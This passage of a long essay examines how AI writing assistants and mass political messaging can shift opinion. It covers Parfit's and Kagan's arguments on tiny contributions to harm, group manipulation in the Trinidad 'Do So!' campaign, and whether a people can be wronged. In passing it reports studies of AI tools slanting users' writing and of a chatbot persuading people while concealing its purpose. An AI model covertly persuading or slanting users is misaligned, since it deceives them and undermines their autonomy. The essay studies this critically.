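The audit covers one topic and posts from 2016, and it did not measure whether the explanations changed readers' minds. A slant also does not mean the claims were false, since a selection of true facts can favour one side. Grok leaned pro-life, while Gemma's edits leaned the other way. If people on a platform used several AI tools with opposite slants, the slants would partly cancel, much as independent errors do in a large electorate. The danger is greatest when one tool, or several with the same slant, is used for most of the conversation.

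### How much amplification to expect in life

The model assumes people leave the AI's wording unchanged, and they mostly do. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political issues and then to edit an AI version until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited the AI version only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to their own paragraph. In a follow-up study, warning people that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme did not make them edit more.

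Readers don't seem to discount the edited text either, at least when nobody tells them AI was used. In another of the experiments, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than paragraphs people had written alone. The advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and was not detectable where it had changed that impression little. Labelling edited posts might make readers more sceptical, but the experiment did not test this.

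Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on average, whichever side they were on. In the simple model, by contrast, the AI pulls everybody towards a single neutral point. An AI that pushes supporters and opponents outwards could make a population more polarised while hardly moving its average.

The assumption about adoption is much less realistic. LinkedIn offered a tool for improving posts for more than two years, then dropped it in 2026. If the AI in the worked example edited a random tenth of posts instead of all of them, the final shift would fall from 0.057 to about 0.007. When Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated people with strong opinions preferring to write for themselves, they found a larger shift towards the AI's bias, which they do not explain.

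People in the model also discuss the topic in repeated rounds until average opinion settles. In the worked example, 90% of the shift happens within five rounds, but nobody knows whether a round corresponds to a day or a year. The model leaves out newspapers, rival campaigns and surprising events, which could push opinion elsewhere. Because each person's innate opinion stays fixed, the population would drift back to its original average if the AI stopped editing. This may be too optimistic, since *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes earlier research in which biased writing assistants changed people's attitudes as well as what they wrote. In the model, that would mean changing the innate opinions too.

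Stubbornness matters most, and there is some reason to think it is too high for amplification. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets in which people made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their estimate. On average, people moved between 32% and 48% of the way towards the advice, depending on how good the adviser seemed. If we treat those figures as values of 1 − λ, stubbornness is between 0.52 and 0.68, and the bias of 0.03 in the worked example would become a shift of between 0.013 and 0.025. The comparison is rough, because estimating a quantity after one piece of advice is unlike hearing from friends about abortion for years, and people may be more or less stubborn about politics.

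Evidence that the underlying model describes online life is limited. The 2017 tutorial reports experimental support in small and medium-sized groups, but *Cascade-driven opinion dynamics on social networks* (2025) points out that this support comes from offline settings where people deal with each other directly, whereas online they mostly see posts, comments and shares. Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, used a related model to predict how 861 online participants revised their judgments, but in an experiment rather than on a platform with millions of users.

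This is consistent with the tiny effect that Kalla found after eight weeks of hidden persuasion, because his experiment compared individuals who had different chatbots and could not detect anything they passed on to friends outside the study. But amplification multiplies the effect on individuals, so doubling a shift of one percentage point gives two, and if there is no shift, the network has nothing to spread. On present evidence, a small slant is more likely to matter because it pushes many people in the same direction than because the network magnifies it. To measure the network's contribution, researchers would have to give an AI editor to randomly chosen communities and compare average opinion there with opinion in communities without one, including among people who never used the tool.

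## Whether many trivial influences add up to a wrong

Small influences can add up to a large effect, but that doesn't show that anyone who contributed did something wrong. Suppose a manipulative message has a one in a thousand chance of changing the vote of each person who receives it, and a million voters receive it. It will change about 1,000 votes and, if those voters all switch from one leading candidate to the other, shift the margin by about 2,000. Yet the sender of any single copy can correctly say that it almost certainly changed nothing.

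Philosophers have argued about this excuse since at least the 1970s, mostly through examples about food, pain and pollution. Few accept it as it stands, but they disagree about what is wrong with it, and the answer affects which kinds of political influence deserve blame.

### Beans and torturers

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover imagined 100 villagers sitting down to lunch with 100 beans each. If 100 bandits each steal one villager's plate, each bandit obviously harms someone. But suppose each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. Nobody would miss one bean, yet the bandits still leave with all 10,000 and the villagers go hungry.

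Glover drew a "principle of divisibility" from the case. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, explains that under this principle, an act that adds too little to a harm for anyone to notice counts as a fraction of that harm, not zero. Each bandit took 100 beans, so each did one lunch's worth of harm.

Glover meant the principle for harms that grow in steps too small to detect. He treated elections differently, because a vote count has a sharp threshold and votes beyond it change nothing. If the million messages leave voters with slightly worse beliefs, each message does a millionth of the damage. But if only the winner matters, a campaign that shifts the margin by 2,000 votes in a race decided by 50,000 does no damage, and neither do its individual messages.

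Dividing up the total also goes wrong when there are more contributors than necessary. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) describes four people who are about to save 100 trapped miners. If I join them, my share of the rescue is 20 lives, which looks better than going elsewhere and saving ten other people by myself. But the four would have saved the miners without me, so by joining them I let the other ten people die.

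Parfit's best-known example starts with 1,000 torturers who have one victim each. Each torturer turns a switch 1,000 times, and although no single turn makes a perceptible difference, the victim ends up in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button once, which turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but none of these "Harmless Torturers" makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

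Parfit thinks each of them acts just as wrongly as he did before. One explanation is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer still inflicts a great deal of suffering in total. Parfit believes this, but he prefers an explanation that does not depend on it. On that explanation, an act that does no harm by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a group of acts that together cause harm. The torturers know that enough others are pressing their buttons to cause severe pain, so each ought to stop.

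The explanations differ in a case where only one torturer presses his button, once, and the victims are already in pain from natural causes. Parfit is inclined to think this is wrong, but he knows many people who disagree. If they are right, an act that would be innocent if done alone can be wrong when others do the same. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, raises the same issue about the faint effects that the Chernobyl and Bhopal disasters may have had on large numbers of people. She accepts Parfit's conclusion but disputes his arguments for it.

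Judging acts as a set works well when either of two campaigns would have been enough to cause the same harm. Suppose a candidate would have won by 1,500 votes, but two unconnected groups each run a manipulative campaign that shifts the margin by 2,000 votes against her. She loses by 2,500. Each group can say that she would have lost without its campaign, just as two people who shoot a man at the same moment can each say that the other's bullet would have killed him. On Parfit's view, both groups act wrongly because together they make her lose.

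### The chance of changing the result

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) thinks we can condemn such acts one at a time. His main example is a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases do not change how many chickens suffer on factory farms. But a shopper who does not know the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the next order of 25, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one chicken's worth of suffering.

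Votes work similarly. Suppose that without the campaign, the gap between the candidates is equally likely to fall anywhere within 50,000 votes either side of a tie. A campaign that moves the gap by 2,000 votes has about a 2% chance of changing the winner. One message has a one in a thousand chance of moving the gap by two votes, and so about a one in 50 million chance of changing the winner. If the worse candidate's victory would harm each of the million voters by the equivalent of £100, the expected harm is £2 million for the campaign and £2 for each message, which may cost less than a penny to send.

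Parfit had used the same reasoning to defend voting. He estimated that one vote in a large, closely contested state has about a one in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. With 200 million Americans affected, voting is worthwhile if the better candidate's victory would benefit the average American by more than half the burden that voting places on the voter.

These figures depend on the voter or campaigner not knowing how close the race is. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018), Mark Budolfson criticises the appeal to expected consequences. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) attributes to him, among other points, the observation that a shopper who learns how much slack there is in the supply chain may be confident that her purchase is nowhere near a trigger. Polls can give a campaigner the same confidence. If they reliably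 show a 20-point lead, the expected effect of the whole campaign on the result, like that of each message, falls almost to zero.

Kagan accepts this consequence. He would see no consequentialist objection to a shopper buying a chicken if the shopper somehow knew that exactly 66 others would be sold that day, leaving aside the example it might set. He would presumably also have to accept that manipulating people into electing the better candidate does good on average. So expected effects are a reasonable guide to when manipulation will damage an election, but they don't explain well what is objectionable about manipulating voters in a safe seat or for a good cause.

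Kagan argues that even harms with no obvious trigger must have one. He imagines a torture machine with 1,000 switches. The victim says he is in no pain when all the switches are off and in agony when they are all on. If no single switch changed how he felt, he would give the same answer at every step and would still deny being in pain at the end. So at least one switch must change how he feels, and anyone who flips a switch risks flipping that one.

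Julia Nefsky replied in 2011 that some harms may have no sharp threshold. When villagers overfish a lake, for example, there may be no particular fish whose removal ends the population's ability to recover, because the line between a healthy and an unhealthy population is vague. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, agrees that Kagan's argument has serious gaps but thinks his conclusion still holds, since the leading theories of vagueness imply that there is a threshold even in such cases. This dispute hardly affects elections, where the law sets a sharp threshold. It matters more for harms such as the loss of public trust in the courts, which thousands of small lies could cause without any one of them marking the point at which trust failed.

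Nefsky does not think Parfit's appeal to groups is enough either. In a version of another of Parfit's examples, 10,000 people can each pour a pint of water into a cart, and the water will be shared among 10,000 men suffering from thirst. Each pint gives each man about a drop. Suppose a donor asks what use her pint would be, and we reply that she would be doing her part to relieve the men's thirst. Nefsky (2023) points out in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* that this reply assumes the pint helps, which is what the donor doubts. Nefsky's own solution, developed in her dissertation, *The Morality of Collective Harm*, is that an act can help bring about a result without making the difference between that result and another. On this view, a manipulative message could help defeat a candidate who would have lost without it.

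### Pollution of the air and of the culture

Feinberg defined an accumulative harm as one that many people's actions cause together when no single person's action would be sufficient (reported in Kernohan 1995, *Rights against Polluters*). Exhaust from many cars, for example, can make people ill even though one car's exhaust does not. Kernohan argues that the language of rights can deal with a single polluter but is inadequate when there are many. People's interests suffer just as much with many polluters, but it is hard to find anyone who has violated their rights.

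A million messages to a million different people may each be as blameless as one car journey and still be bad enough in total to justify a limit. The case for a limit would then rest on protecting voters' interests and would not require showing that any sender wronged anyone.

In *Liberalism, Equality, and Cultural Oppression* (1998), Kernohan extends the idea to what people believe. He describes "cultural pollution", in which an oppressive culture sustains false assumptions about who is entitled to what. This pollution damages people's self-respect and their knowledge of what is good, so diffusely that they don't notice. He concludes that a liberal state committed to moral equality must take a strong role in reforming the culture.

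The comparison with pollution is imperfect because smoke damages a person's lungs whatever she thinks of it, whereas a political message has to persuade her. If she considers an argument and accepts it, the change in her opinion is partly her own doing. The comparison fits better when a message exploits a flaw in her judgment that she cannot see or correct. Scientists can also measure soot without agreeing about politics, but somebody has to decide that a widespread belief is false or harmful before calling it pollution, and political opponents will often disagree about that.

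### One sender or many

We judge the torturer who turned his switch 1,000 times for the severe pain he inflicted over the day, even though no single turn hurt. Likewise, an organisation that sends a million manipulative messages is responsible for a campaign that changed about 1,000 votes. It cannot defend itself by considering each message separately. The same is true of a company that chooses a single setting for a system used by millions.

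Having a single sender does not fully settle whether the influences add up to a wrong, because the effect is still spread thinly among the recipients. In a similar case from Parfit, a commuter who drives instead of taking the bus might delay 1,000 other people by two seconds each, for a total of over half an hour. None of them has much to complain about. Parfit thinks this shows a limit of common-sense morality, which works best in small communities, where anyone who does a lot of harm must be harming somebody noticeably. But in an election, the scattered effects combine in the result. If the campaign changes the winner, everyone lives under a different government, which may matter to them far more than a two-second delay.

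The puzzle about senders arises again if 1,000 supporters independently decide to send 1,000 of the messages each. Each can expect to change about one vote, and none has run a campaign. Parfit's account applies to people who know what the others are doing, but it does not clearly apply to someone who forwards a misleading video to his friends without knowing that thousands of strangers are doing the same.

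It can also be unclear which supporters caused the harm. If 1,000 votes switch when 601 would have been enough, no single supporter was necessary, and any group that switched 601 votes could have done it without the rest. Parfit discusses a similar case, in which five people take part in a rescue that needs four, and he handles such surpluses by asking what each person had reason to believe at the time. A supporter who expected a close race therefore has less of an excuse than one who reasonably thought it was already decided.

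A campaign could not escape blame by dividing its million messages among 1,000 contractors. The Harmless Torturers reorganised their work in roughly this way, and it would be strange if dividing the work differently turned a serious wrong into a series of innocent acts. Whoever arranged the division would also be responsible for the whole campaign. Blame is harder to assign when nobody arranged or intended the result.

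### Adding up harms and adding up wrongs

Two equally effective manipulative campaigns may cancel out and leave the election result unchanged. But if trying to manipulate a voter wrongs her, a voter targeted by both campaigns has been wronged twice, because the second attempt doesn't make up for the first.

If attempting to manipulate someone is enough to wrong them, a campaign that targets a million people commits a million wrongs, even if it changes only about 1,000 votes. Counting wrongs this way also avoids the puzzle about tiny contributions, because each attempt is wrong on its own, though perhaps only slightly. So a campaigner in a safe seat would still have a reason not to send a manipulative message.

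It is less clear how bad a million small wrongs are together. A shopkeeper who secretly overcharges a million customers by a penny each has taken £10,000, and we would not let him keep it just because each customer lost only a penny. We should judge how serious his conduct was by the total, but no customer has as strong a complaint as a pensioner who loses £10,000 to a single thief. A manipulative campaign can likewise be a serious matter even if every voter it wronged would be right not to mind.

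### Permissible parts and ordinary campaigning

An act that is permissible alone may not be permissible once enough others are doing it, so a million influences could be wrong together even if each would be permissible on its own. Parfit's fishermen are an example. If one fisherman takes a slightly larger catch, he does trivial harm to anyone else, and he does no wrong if the others hold back. When they all take more, they ruin the lake and cannot feed their children.

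Many trivial influences can add up to a wrong only if they actually occur. Nefsky notes that if everyone in a city walked down her quiet street at once, people would be crushed, but this gives her no reason to avoid walking there by herself. Similarly, a slightly misleading post does not become a serious wrong merely because a million such posts would be harmful.

The objection is stronger against some arguments than others, depending on why each influence is permissible. If a message is permissible only because its effect is small, that reason no longer holds when someone sends a million such messages. If it is permissible because it gives people accurate reasons and lets them make up their own minds, that remains true however many people receive it. People may still have other grounds to object to honest messages, for example if one rich candidate buys so much advertising that nobody hears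 her rivals, but that objection would be about unequal influence rather than manipulation.

This also answers much of the worry that the argument would condemn all advertising and campaigning. A million accurate leaflets about a transport plan might change 1,000 votes too, but the candidate who loses those votes has no more reason to complain than the senator who lost to a better argument. A critic of a campaign still has to show that it manipulated people.

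The worry is more serious for legal restrictions. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* distinguishes two readings of Mill's principle that the state may restrict competent adults' freedom only to prevent harm to others. The narrower reading lets the state interfere only with conduct that is itself harmful, which makes it hard to justify restricting a message that changes nothing. The broader reading also lets the state restrict harmless conduct if doing so prevents harm. That could justify a cap on mass political messages from honest and manipulative campaigners alike.

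Much ordinary campaigning falls somewhere between fair argument and serious trickery. Candidates pose with their dogs, repeat slogans until they sound familiar, and put ominous music behind their opponents' faces. If these methods exploit small flaws in people's reasoning, a defender cannot dismiss them as too trivial to matter, because ignoring tiny effects on very large numbers of people is one of the mistakes Parfit identifies. A better defence is that voters know the conventions and allow for them, as footballers expect opponents to feint. Another is that such methods get people to pay attention to politics at all, which may outweigh a mild objection to them. The first defence fails for a chatbot that conceals its purpose, as Kalla's did, because people cannot allow for a method they don't know is being used on them.

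## How a group can be manipulated when its members barely are

To shift an election by two points, a campaign needs enough voters to behave differently, no matter which ones, and it can achieve this without controlling any of them. Two accounts therefore locate the manipulation in the group. Benn and Lazar think that such campaigns exploit weaknesses in how groups make decisions. Pham and colleagues think that a campaign can stop a group from acting on its own will while leaving each member's autonomy, or capacity to govern herself, intact.

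### Exploiting a failure to coordinate

Many critics of targeted advertising say it has us under remote control. Benn and Lazar doubt this is true of any one person. The advertising rarely works on a given individual, and when it does, she usually loses little. Even someone who switches her vote is hardly worse off, because her vote almost certainly would not have decided the result.

They worry more about stochastic manipulation, which rarely changes any one person but still shifts the group. Accurate leaflets can do that too, so shifting a group isn't enough to count as manipulation. On their account, manipulating an individual undermines her ability to choose in line with her goals, for example by exploiting her biases. Stochastic manipulation similarly exploits a group's failure to coordinate.

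In their clearest example, Amazon nudges customers towards products with its Prime badge, and each customer may get a better deal by following the nudge. But together their purchases drive out Amazon's competitors and concentrate power over retail in one company, which all of the customers may regret.

Benn and Lazar don't spell out how this works in elections, but a similar explanation is possible. One vote hardly ever decides an election, so a busy voter has little reason to spend an evening checking a claim about a candidate. A million voters who all reason like this are easy to mislead, and none of them can fix the problem by being more careful. This doesn't explain every case, though. If a frightening advertisement moves a few thousand people who would have fallen for it anyway, it has exploited their individual fears, and coordination plays little part.

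Benn and Lazar also deny that stochastic manipulation gravely wrongs individuals. Suppose someone tries to manipulate 100 people, with a 1% chance of success each time, and succeeds with one. They assume that a failed attempt is nearly as wrong as a successful one. So if the one success were as serious as manipulating someone with near certainty, the other 99 people would have almost as strong a complaint as a victim of near-certain manipulation. That seems absurd, so they conclude that an attempt with a low chance of success shows less disrespect than one that is nearly certain to work, even when it succeeds.

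Their assumption about failed attempts is questionable. By their own account, manipulation is wrong partly because it disrespects people and partly because it undermines their autonomy, and the 99 kept their autonomy. A failed attempt could therefore be much less wrong than a successful one. It is also unclear that a sender shows less disrespect by treating a million people as interchangeable. But if the conclusion is right, the campaign wrongs individuals only slightly, and most of what makes it objectionable must be something else.

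Benn and Lazar think the wrong lies mainly in power. A few people have the means to move whole populations towards their own goals, which would be troubling even if we liked the results. They also worry about suspicion. If some of your fellow citizens might be Cylons, humanoid robots in the television series *Battlestar Galactica* whom a central controller can reprogram at any time, you would find it hard to argue with anyone in good faith, even if there were few Cylons or none. People tend to think that online influence works on others but not on themselves, so it can damage trust even when it doesn't work. The technology companies know how well it works, but they leave everyone else to guess.

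### A definition for groups

Pham and colleagues adapt Klenk's definition of individual manipulation from *(Online) Manipulation*, in which the manipulator doesn't care whether the method reveals any reasons to the other person. The test is whether the manipulator would have chosen the method even if it revealed no reasons. Klenk gives the example of a meditation app that sends its users reminders. The reminders are manipulative if the designers only wanted people to open the app more often, but not if the designers would have dropped them if they hadn't shown people why meditation was worthwhile. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk explains that he now calls the manipulator's attitude indifference rather than carelessness because the old word made people think of lazy manipulators instead of cunning ones.

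In the version for groups, someone aims to manipulate a group when two conditions hold:

- she aims for the group to perform some act by means of a tactic, and
- she disregards whether the tactic reveals any reasons the group may have to perform it.

Manipulation of a group counts as *emergent* if it has three further features. It is holistic, meaning it does not reduce to the manipulation of individuals. Many combinations of members could produce it, so it does not depend on which members respond. And it involves powers or regularities that exist only at the group level, such as the mobilisation of a social movement.

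Pham and colleagues distinguish two forms of group manipulation, which can occur together. In the "stochastic" form, a campaign contacts a great many people expecting to change the behaviour of only a few, which is enough for its purpose. This works better if the audience already half agrees with the message. In the "fragmented" form, the message reaches people through local sources they trust, such as influencers, who may not know where it came from. It appears to be part of a genuine movement, but a central group with a hidden agenda produces it.

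### The "Do So!" campaign

Their main example comes from the 2010 general election in Trinidad and Tobago. Voters of Indian descent there tend to support the United National Congress and voters of African descent the People's National Movement, and neither group has a majority. During the campaign, a pensioner named Percy Villafana stood with his arms crossed to stop the prime minister, Patrick Manning, from walking onto his property. Crossed arms became the emblem of a youth protest called "Do So!", which spread through graffiti and Facebook.

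SCL, the British parent company of Cambridge Analytica, was behind much of it. In *Ex-FIFA Executive Jack Warner Financed “Election Engineering” Campaign in Trinidad*, Delić and Bassant report that a former SCL employee told the FBI that Warner, an opposition politician and football official, had paid for the campaign. Emails they obtained mention a $62,000 payment to SCL and show that Warner's lawyer sent the firm a list of marginal constituencies to concentrate on. Warner has denied involvement to the local press.

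Alexander Nix, who later ran Cambridge Analytica, explained the strategy in a recorded sales presentation. The campaign aimed to make young people of all backgrounds apathetic about voting. Young Indo-Trinidadians would vote anyway because their parents would tell them to, while young Afro-Trinidadians would stay at home. Nix said that turnout among 18- to 35-year-olds differed between the two groups by about 40%. He claimed that this moved the result by some 6%, enough to decide what he called a very tight race.

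No independent measurement supports either figure. Both come from a man trying to sell his company's services, and the official results fit them badly. According to Georgetown University's *Trinidad and Tobago / Trinidad y Tobago* (2010), the opposition coalition won 59.8% of the vote to the governing party's 39.5%, and 29 seats to 12. Stabroek News' *Digital deceptions* (2018) quotes Cambridge Analytica's website calling the result a "landslide victory". The coalition could have lost eight seats and still had a majority, so the campaign would have had to decide at least nine constituencies to change the government.

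Turnout also rose, from 66.0% in 2007 to 69.9% in 2010, according to IFES, an organisation that compiles election data. The national figures aren't broken down by age or ethnicity, so turnout may still have fallen among young Afro-Trinidadians. But a simpler explanation for the result is that the opposition parties formed a coalition. Global Voices' *Trinidad and Tobago election landslide* (2010) suggests that Manning may have been counting on another split in the opposition vote when he called the election early.

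Other evidence also casts doubt on the firm's boasts. *Claims about Cambridge Analytica's role in Africa*, published in The Conversation, describes how researchers set up several Facebook profiles before elections in Kenya, where the firm also worked. Every profile received the same negative messages, whatever its background. Pham and colleagues acknowledge both Nix's reputation for exaggeration and the doubts about whether such tactics work. They define manipulation by what the manipulator aims at, so a campaign can be manipulative even if it fails. But they also claim that "Do So!" prevented the political process from reflecting the democratic will, which is true only if the campaign had an effect.

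People at SCL disagree about the aim as well. Sven Hughes, its former head of elections, told Delić and Bassant that he devised the campaign without Nix and wanted voters to feel able to stand up to an increasingly autocratic government. He denied targeting anyone by race, though an SCL polling report described the campaign as focused on Afro-Trinidadians. On Nix's account, the firm would have used any slogan that kept the right people at home. If we believe Hughes, the firm may have chosen the crossed arms because they drew attention to a reason for protest, in which case the campaign might not meet the definition.

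### How an assembly can defeat its own wishes

Pham and colleagues say that each young person who stayed at home might look back on that choice and accept it as her own, but that young voters as a group could not. They take this test from the philosopher John Christman, who holds that a decision is autonomous only if the person would not feel alienated from it after adequate reflection. To show that a group can fail the test when its members pass, they describe an assembly of well-informed, reasonable citizens who all want some public good, such as a clinic. Vague rumours of free-riders spread. Everyone is willing to contribute, but no one can be confident that the others will, so each sensibly decides to contribute nothing, and the assembly fails to support a plan that all its members support.

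Some numbers show how little has to change in anyone's mind. Suppose there are 100 members, the clinic is worth £300 to each of them, and it will open only if all of them pay £100, which they can't get back. A member should pay if she thinks there is more than a one in three chance that all the others will. If she is 99% sure of each of the other 99, and treats their decisions as independent, the chance is about 37% and she pays. If the rumours reduce her confidence in each of them to 98%, it falls to about 14% and she keeps her money. A loss of one percentage point of trust has turned a unanimous yes into a unanimous no. (Few real projects need every single contribution, so the drop would usually be less sudden.)

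According to Pham and colleagues, this kind of distrust weakens democratic legitimacy, because a group that cannot rely on its members cannot turn their wishes into decisions. They make a similar argument about trust in institutions such as the independent news media, which the Internet Research Agency tried to undermine.

The assembly example shows that a group can be alienated from its decision in this way, but it is a poor match for "Do So!". The assembly's members all want the same thing, whereas voters in Trinidad and Tobago, including young voters, were divided. If Nix was right, young voters who favoured the opposition benefited from the others' abstention. The example fits better if we consider only young people who wanted Manning's party to win and stayed at home because one vote seemed not to matter. But some of them may have wanted to punish Manning, in which case they got what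 they wanted.

Nix's boasts may have damaged trust more than the graffiti did. After a 2019 documentary, *The Great Hack*, broadcast his account, officials of the party that had lost by twenty points questioned the election's legitimacy. Benn and Lazar describe this kind of suspicion, and critics can add to it when they repeat a firm's sales claims as fact.

### Whether the effect reduces to individuals

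A sceptic can reply that "Do So!" was just many small influences. If it kept 5,000 people at home, its effect was 5,000 individual abstentions. A different 5,000 would have worked just as well, but many combinations of donations can also raise £5,000 for a charity, and the total is still nothing more than the donations.

Klenk's definition makes this reply stronger. Pham and colleagues infer that the manipulation was not individual partly because hardly anyone lost her autonomy. But for Klenk, whether an act is manipulative depends on the manipulator's aims, not the target's response. If SCL hoped that anyone who saw the graffiti would stay at home, and didn't care whether it gave them a reason to, it tried to manipulate all of them. Pham and colleagues could answer that SCL had no particular person in mind. That seems a weak defence, since someone can try to manipulate everyone who sees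 a message without knowing who they will be.

Distrust is harder to break down in this way. Klenk retells a wartime case from the philosophers Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville, in which Japanese propagandists promised good treatment to African American soldiers who defected. The African American soldiers knew the promise was false, but white soldiers could not be sure that they knew, or that other white soldiers trusted the African American soldiers. The propaganda worked without anyone having to believe it, because the army could no longer assume that everybody would stay and fight, and it withdrew the African American units.

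We can describe this entirely in terms of what individual soldiers believed, including what they believed about one another, so the example doesn't prove that the group had a mind of its own or was a separate victim. But a list of how far the propaganda misled each soldier about the promise would leave out what went wrong, and reassuring one soldier would not have fixed the problem. The case for emergent manipulation is therefore much stronger when a campaign attacks people's confidence in each other than when it only changes some votes.

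### Ordinary get-out-the-vote work

Suppose a party texts a million of its supporters on the eve of an election. It has tested twenty wordings and chosen the one that got the most people to vote, a warning that their neighbours could find out who stayed at home. The party is contacting many people who already agree with it, and it needs only a few thousand of them to respond, no matter which ones. It would also have chosen that wording whether or not the warning gave anyone a reason to vote. The party therefore meets both conditions for manipulating a group, as well as those for the stochastic form.

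Klenk accepts that much everyday influence, including much of what sellers do, is manipulative on his definition, but he says that manipulative influence need not be wrong. His position is consistent, but it means that showing a campaign to be manipulative in this sense doesn't yet show that anyone should object to it.

Pham and colleagues argue that both forms matter morally because they are intended to increase mistrust. This would excuse most get-out-the-vote work, but it might also excuse "Do So!" if SCL wanted young voters to feel apathy rather than mistrust. Concealment seems a better reason to treat the two differently. Voters who get a text from a party know who wants their vote and can discount the message accordingly, while few of the young people who painted crossed arms on walls could have known that a British consultancy was encouraging them.

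The two campaigns also differ in how they affect people's say in the election. Getting 10,000 of your own supporters to vote changes the gap between the parties by exactly as much as getting 10,000 of your rival's supporters to stay at home, but the second campaign works by getting people to give up their say. The definition leaves out this difference, although it is probably what most people find objectionable about "Do So!".

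### Whether a group has reasons to disregard

The second condition in the definition concerns whether a tactic disregards reasons *the group* may have *for* doing what the manipulator wants. Pham and colleagues say that "Do So!" was manipulative because it was indifferent to young voters' interest in voting, but that interest is a reason against abstaining, which is what the campaign wanted them to do. A campaign could scrupulously present the reasons to abstain, such as corruption, and still not care about what abstainers would lose. To condemn "Do So!" for its indifference to voters' interests, Pham and colleagues would need to add a condition about the group's interests.

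It is also doubtful that young voters, as a group, have reasons of their own. Castro, who co-wrote the emergent manipulation chapter, later took up a related question about harm with Aylsworth. *The Duty to Promote Digital Minimalism in Group Agents* argues that a group can suffer a harm of its own only if it is organised well enough to pursue its interests collectively. If somebody embezzles from a pension fund, the harm is just the sum of the pensioners' losses. But if Manchester United's star player is injured, the club loses a chance at a trophy that no player could win alone. On Aylsworth and Castro's view, ethnic groups as such lack the necessary organisation, though advocacy organisations such as the NAACP have it. By that standard, neither young voters nor young Afro-Trinidadians are organised enough to be harmed as a group.

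A democratic state does qualify, in their view. So the definition may work better if the group SCL tried to manipulate was the whole electorate and the act it wanted was the election of the coalition. An electorate at least does something together when it chooses a government. Aylsworth and Castro prefer to say that some organised groups have moral status themselves, but they think their argument holds without this claim. Someone who believes that only individuals matter can say that undermining a state's self-government wrongs its citizens, because each has an interest in the state being able to govern itself. The victims would then be individuals, including people who never saw the graffiti.

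## Whether a people can be wronged

Suppose a country holds a referendum on selling its public water company. Ten million people vote, and the sale wins by 5,040,000 votes to 4,960,000. Journalists then discover that some of the country's own investors ran hundreds of fake accounts posing as ordinary neighbours, so that selling looked like the view most people already held. The accounts reached four million voters and switched 100,000 of them, or 1% of everyone who voted, from No to Yes. Without the accounts, the sale would have lost by 120,000 votes. (In a real case nobody would know these figures so exactly.)

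The investors manipulated the people they got to switch, and arguably tried to manipulate everyone they reached. But journalists would probably write that the investors had cheated the country, which is a different complaint. The wronged party might be the people as a single body, the citizens jointly, or each citizen separately.

### The people as a victim in its own right

A supplier who defrauds a university owes money to the university, and still owes it after every current student and lecturer has left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* describes a "corporate" conception of group rights, on which a right belongs to the group itself rather than to its members jointly. Not every group can hold such a right. The philosopher Peter French distinguishes mere collections, such as people at a bus stop, from organisations such as the Red Cross, which have offices and decision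 procedures and stay the same when members come and go.

Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a stricter test. A group is an agent only if it can form beliefs and desires, act on them, and keep them at least minimally consistent. It has rights only if it can also take part in a system of obligations, as a company does when it signs and keeps a contract.

A political party can pass this test, and so can a state, which pays debts that earlier governments ran up. An electorate does much worse. Suppose a country has a balanced budget and three equal groups of voters. One group wants to cut taxes, keep spending the same and borrow the difference. Another wants to cut both taxes and spending and keep the budget balanced. The last wants to leave everything as it is. Each voter's views are consistent. But if the country holds three referendums, two-thirds will vote to cut taxes, two-thirds to keep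 spending the same and two-thirds to keep the budget balanced, though the three can't be done together. A cabinet that reached those three conclusions could notice the conflict and give one of them up, but the electorate has no meeting at which anyone could point it out.

Pettit (2024), in *The Two Roles of Deliberation in Democracy*, also distinguishes people who deliberate in their own names from people who deliberate in the name of their group. Citizens arguing about the water company mostly speak for themselves, whereas ministers deciding how to carry out the sale speak for the state.

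A defender of the corporate view could treat the electorate as an organ of the state, as a shareholders' meeting is an organ of a company. Whoever deceives the meeting wrongs the company, so on this view the investors wronged the state by deceiving the electorate. This fits Aylsworth and Castro's view that a democratic state is organised enough to suffer harms of its own. But it is odd to call the state a victim if its government wanted the sale all along and welcomes the money.

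Another option is to stop requiring that a group be an agent before it can be wronged. Keith Graham points out that a group can be treated unjustly without being able to act morally, and Dwight Newman holds that a group has an interest in whatever makes its life go better as a group. People already talk about nations this way. For example, they thought of the Poles as one nation through long periods when Poland had no political independence.

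Lovett and Zuehl, in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, reject the idea of a group agent called "The People" because it is hard to say why any citizen should care about its autonomy. Its will is supposed to be distinct from every citizen's, so it is unclear how its autonomy could serve a citizen's interest in her own. A defender could reply that citizens do care about their country's independence, as supporters care about their club. But some citizens don't, and the investors seem to have wronged them too.

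### A right that citizens hold jointly

There may be something between one big agent and a heap of individuals. Pettit (2005), in *Rawls's political ontology*, attributes an in-between picture of the people to the liberal philosopher John Rawls. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explains how a group of that sort could hold a right. On his account, a collective right exists when three conditions hold:

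- human interests justify placing somebody under a duty,
- these are interests that people have, as members of a group, in a public good, meaning one that is open to all of them and that one member can enjoy without leaving less for the rest, and
- no single member's interest in that good would be enough to justify the duty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a city whose traffic endangers pedestrians. One pedestrian's interest in safe walkways does not oblige the city to build them, but the combined interests of all its pedestrians might. If so, the pedestrians would have a right as a group that no one of them has individually.

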